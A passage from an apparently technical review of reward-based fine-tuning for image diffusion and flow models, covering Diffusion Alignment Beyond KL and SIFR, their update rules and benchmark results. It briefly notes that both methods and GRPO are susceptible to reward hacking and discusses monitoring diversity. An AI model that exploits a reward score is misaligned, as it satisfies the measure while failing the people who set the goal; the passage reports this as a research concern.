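This method is attractive when a flow map and a differentiable reward are already available and generation must be fast. It does not provide calibrated probabilities or guarantee that outputs stay within the base model's range.

### Changing the loss or the update

Despite its title, *Diffusion Alignment Beyond KL* keeps the tilted distribution as its target, with all its properties and weaknesses, and changes only the loss. It trains diffusion models by minimising, at each denoising step, the variance of r(x)/β − log( p(x)/p_base(x) ). This expression is constant at p*. As with trajectory balance, samples from the current model give the usual KL gradient, but the main advantage is that samples can also come from other sources.

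The method also has to assign rewards to half-finished pictures, and the team tried two ways to do this on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The first raised HPSv2 from 0.237 to 0.272 and reduced diversity from 0.439 to 0.367. The second reached an HPSv2 of 0.282 with a diversity of 0.292. GRPO did worse than the first on both measures, with an HPSv2 of 0.268 and a diversity of 0.322. The team describes both its method and GRPO as susceptible to reward hacking.

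*SIFR* (Stable Signed Flow Reinforcement; Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does not use a fixed target. In each round it generates pictures, gives each one an advantage A (its standardised reward), and refits the velocity with A as the weight, which moves the model towards good pictures and away from bad ones. A squared error with negative weights has no minimum, so training on it alone can diverge. SIFR therefore limits how far the velocity may drift from a reference model in each round, and adjusts a multiplier μ to enforce the limit.

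If the reference velocity v_ref is exact for the reference model's own samples, the solution for one round is

v = v_ref + Cov( A, D | X_t = x ) / ( E[ A | X_t = x ] + μ ),

where D is again the direction from noise to data. For large μ this is a small step in the direction that Tilt Matching uses, so each round tilts the current model slightly. But the reference is a moving average of recent models, so the limit controls the speed of training and not the total distance from the base model. Tilt Matching stops at a chosen β, whereas SIFR keeps tilting for as long as someone keeps training.

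That may be why SIFR keeps improving. On Cosmos 3 Super Text2Image, an NVIDIA model with 64 billion parameters, Reinforce Adjoint Matching and DiffusionNFT levelled off at a PickScore of about 24.4 over 2,000 rounds. SIFR passed that score in about a quarter of the rounds and kept improving. After training on three preference scores together, SIFR also had the highest ImageReward and HPSv3 scores for all three image models in the study, although it had not trained on either. When Liao and colleagues set the negative advantages to zero, training collapsed with or without the drift penalty.

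The gains on scores not used in training are evidence against simple reward hacking. However, the main results don't measure diversity, which endless tilting would probably reduce. SIFR looks most useful when the reward is hard to exploit, such as a check that a picture contains the right text, and when someone monitors other measures and decides when to stop. Liao and colleagues mention a second limit, on drift from a frozen model, which could bound the total change, but they don't use it by default.
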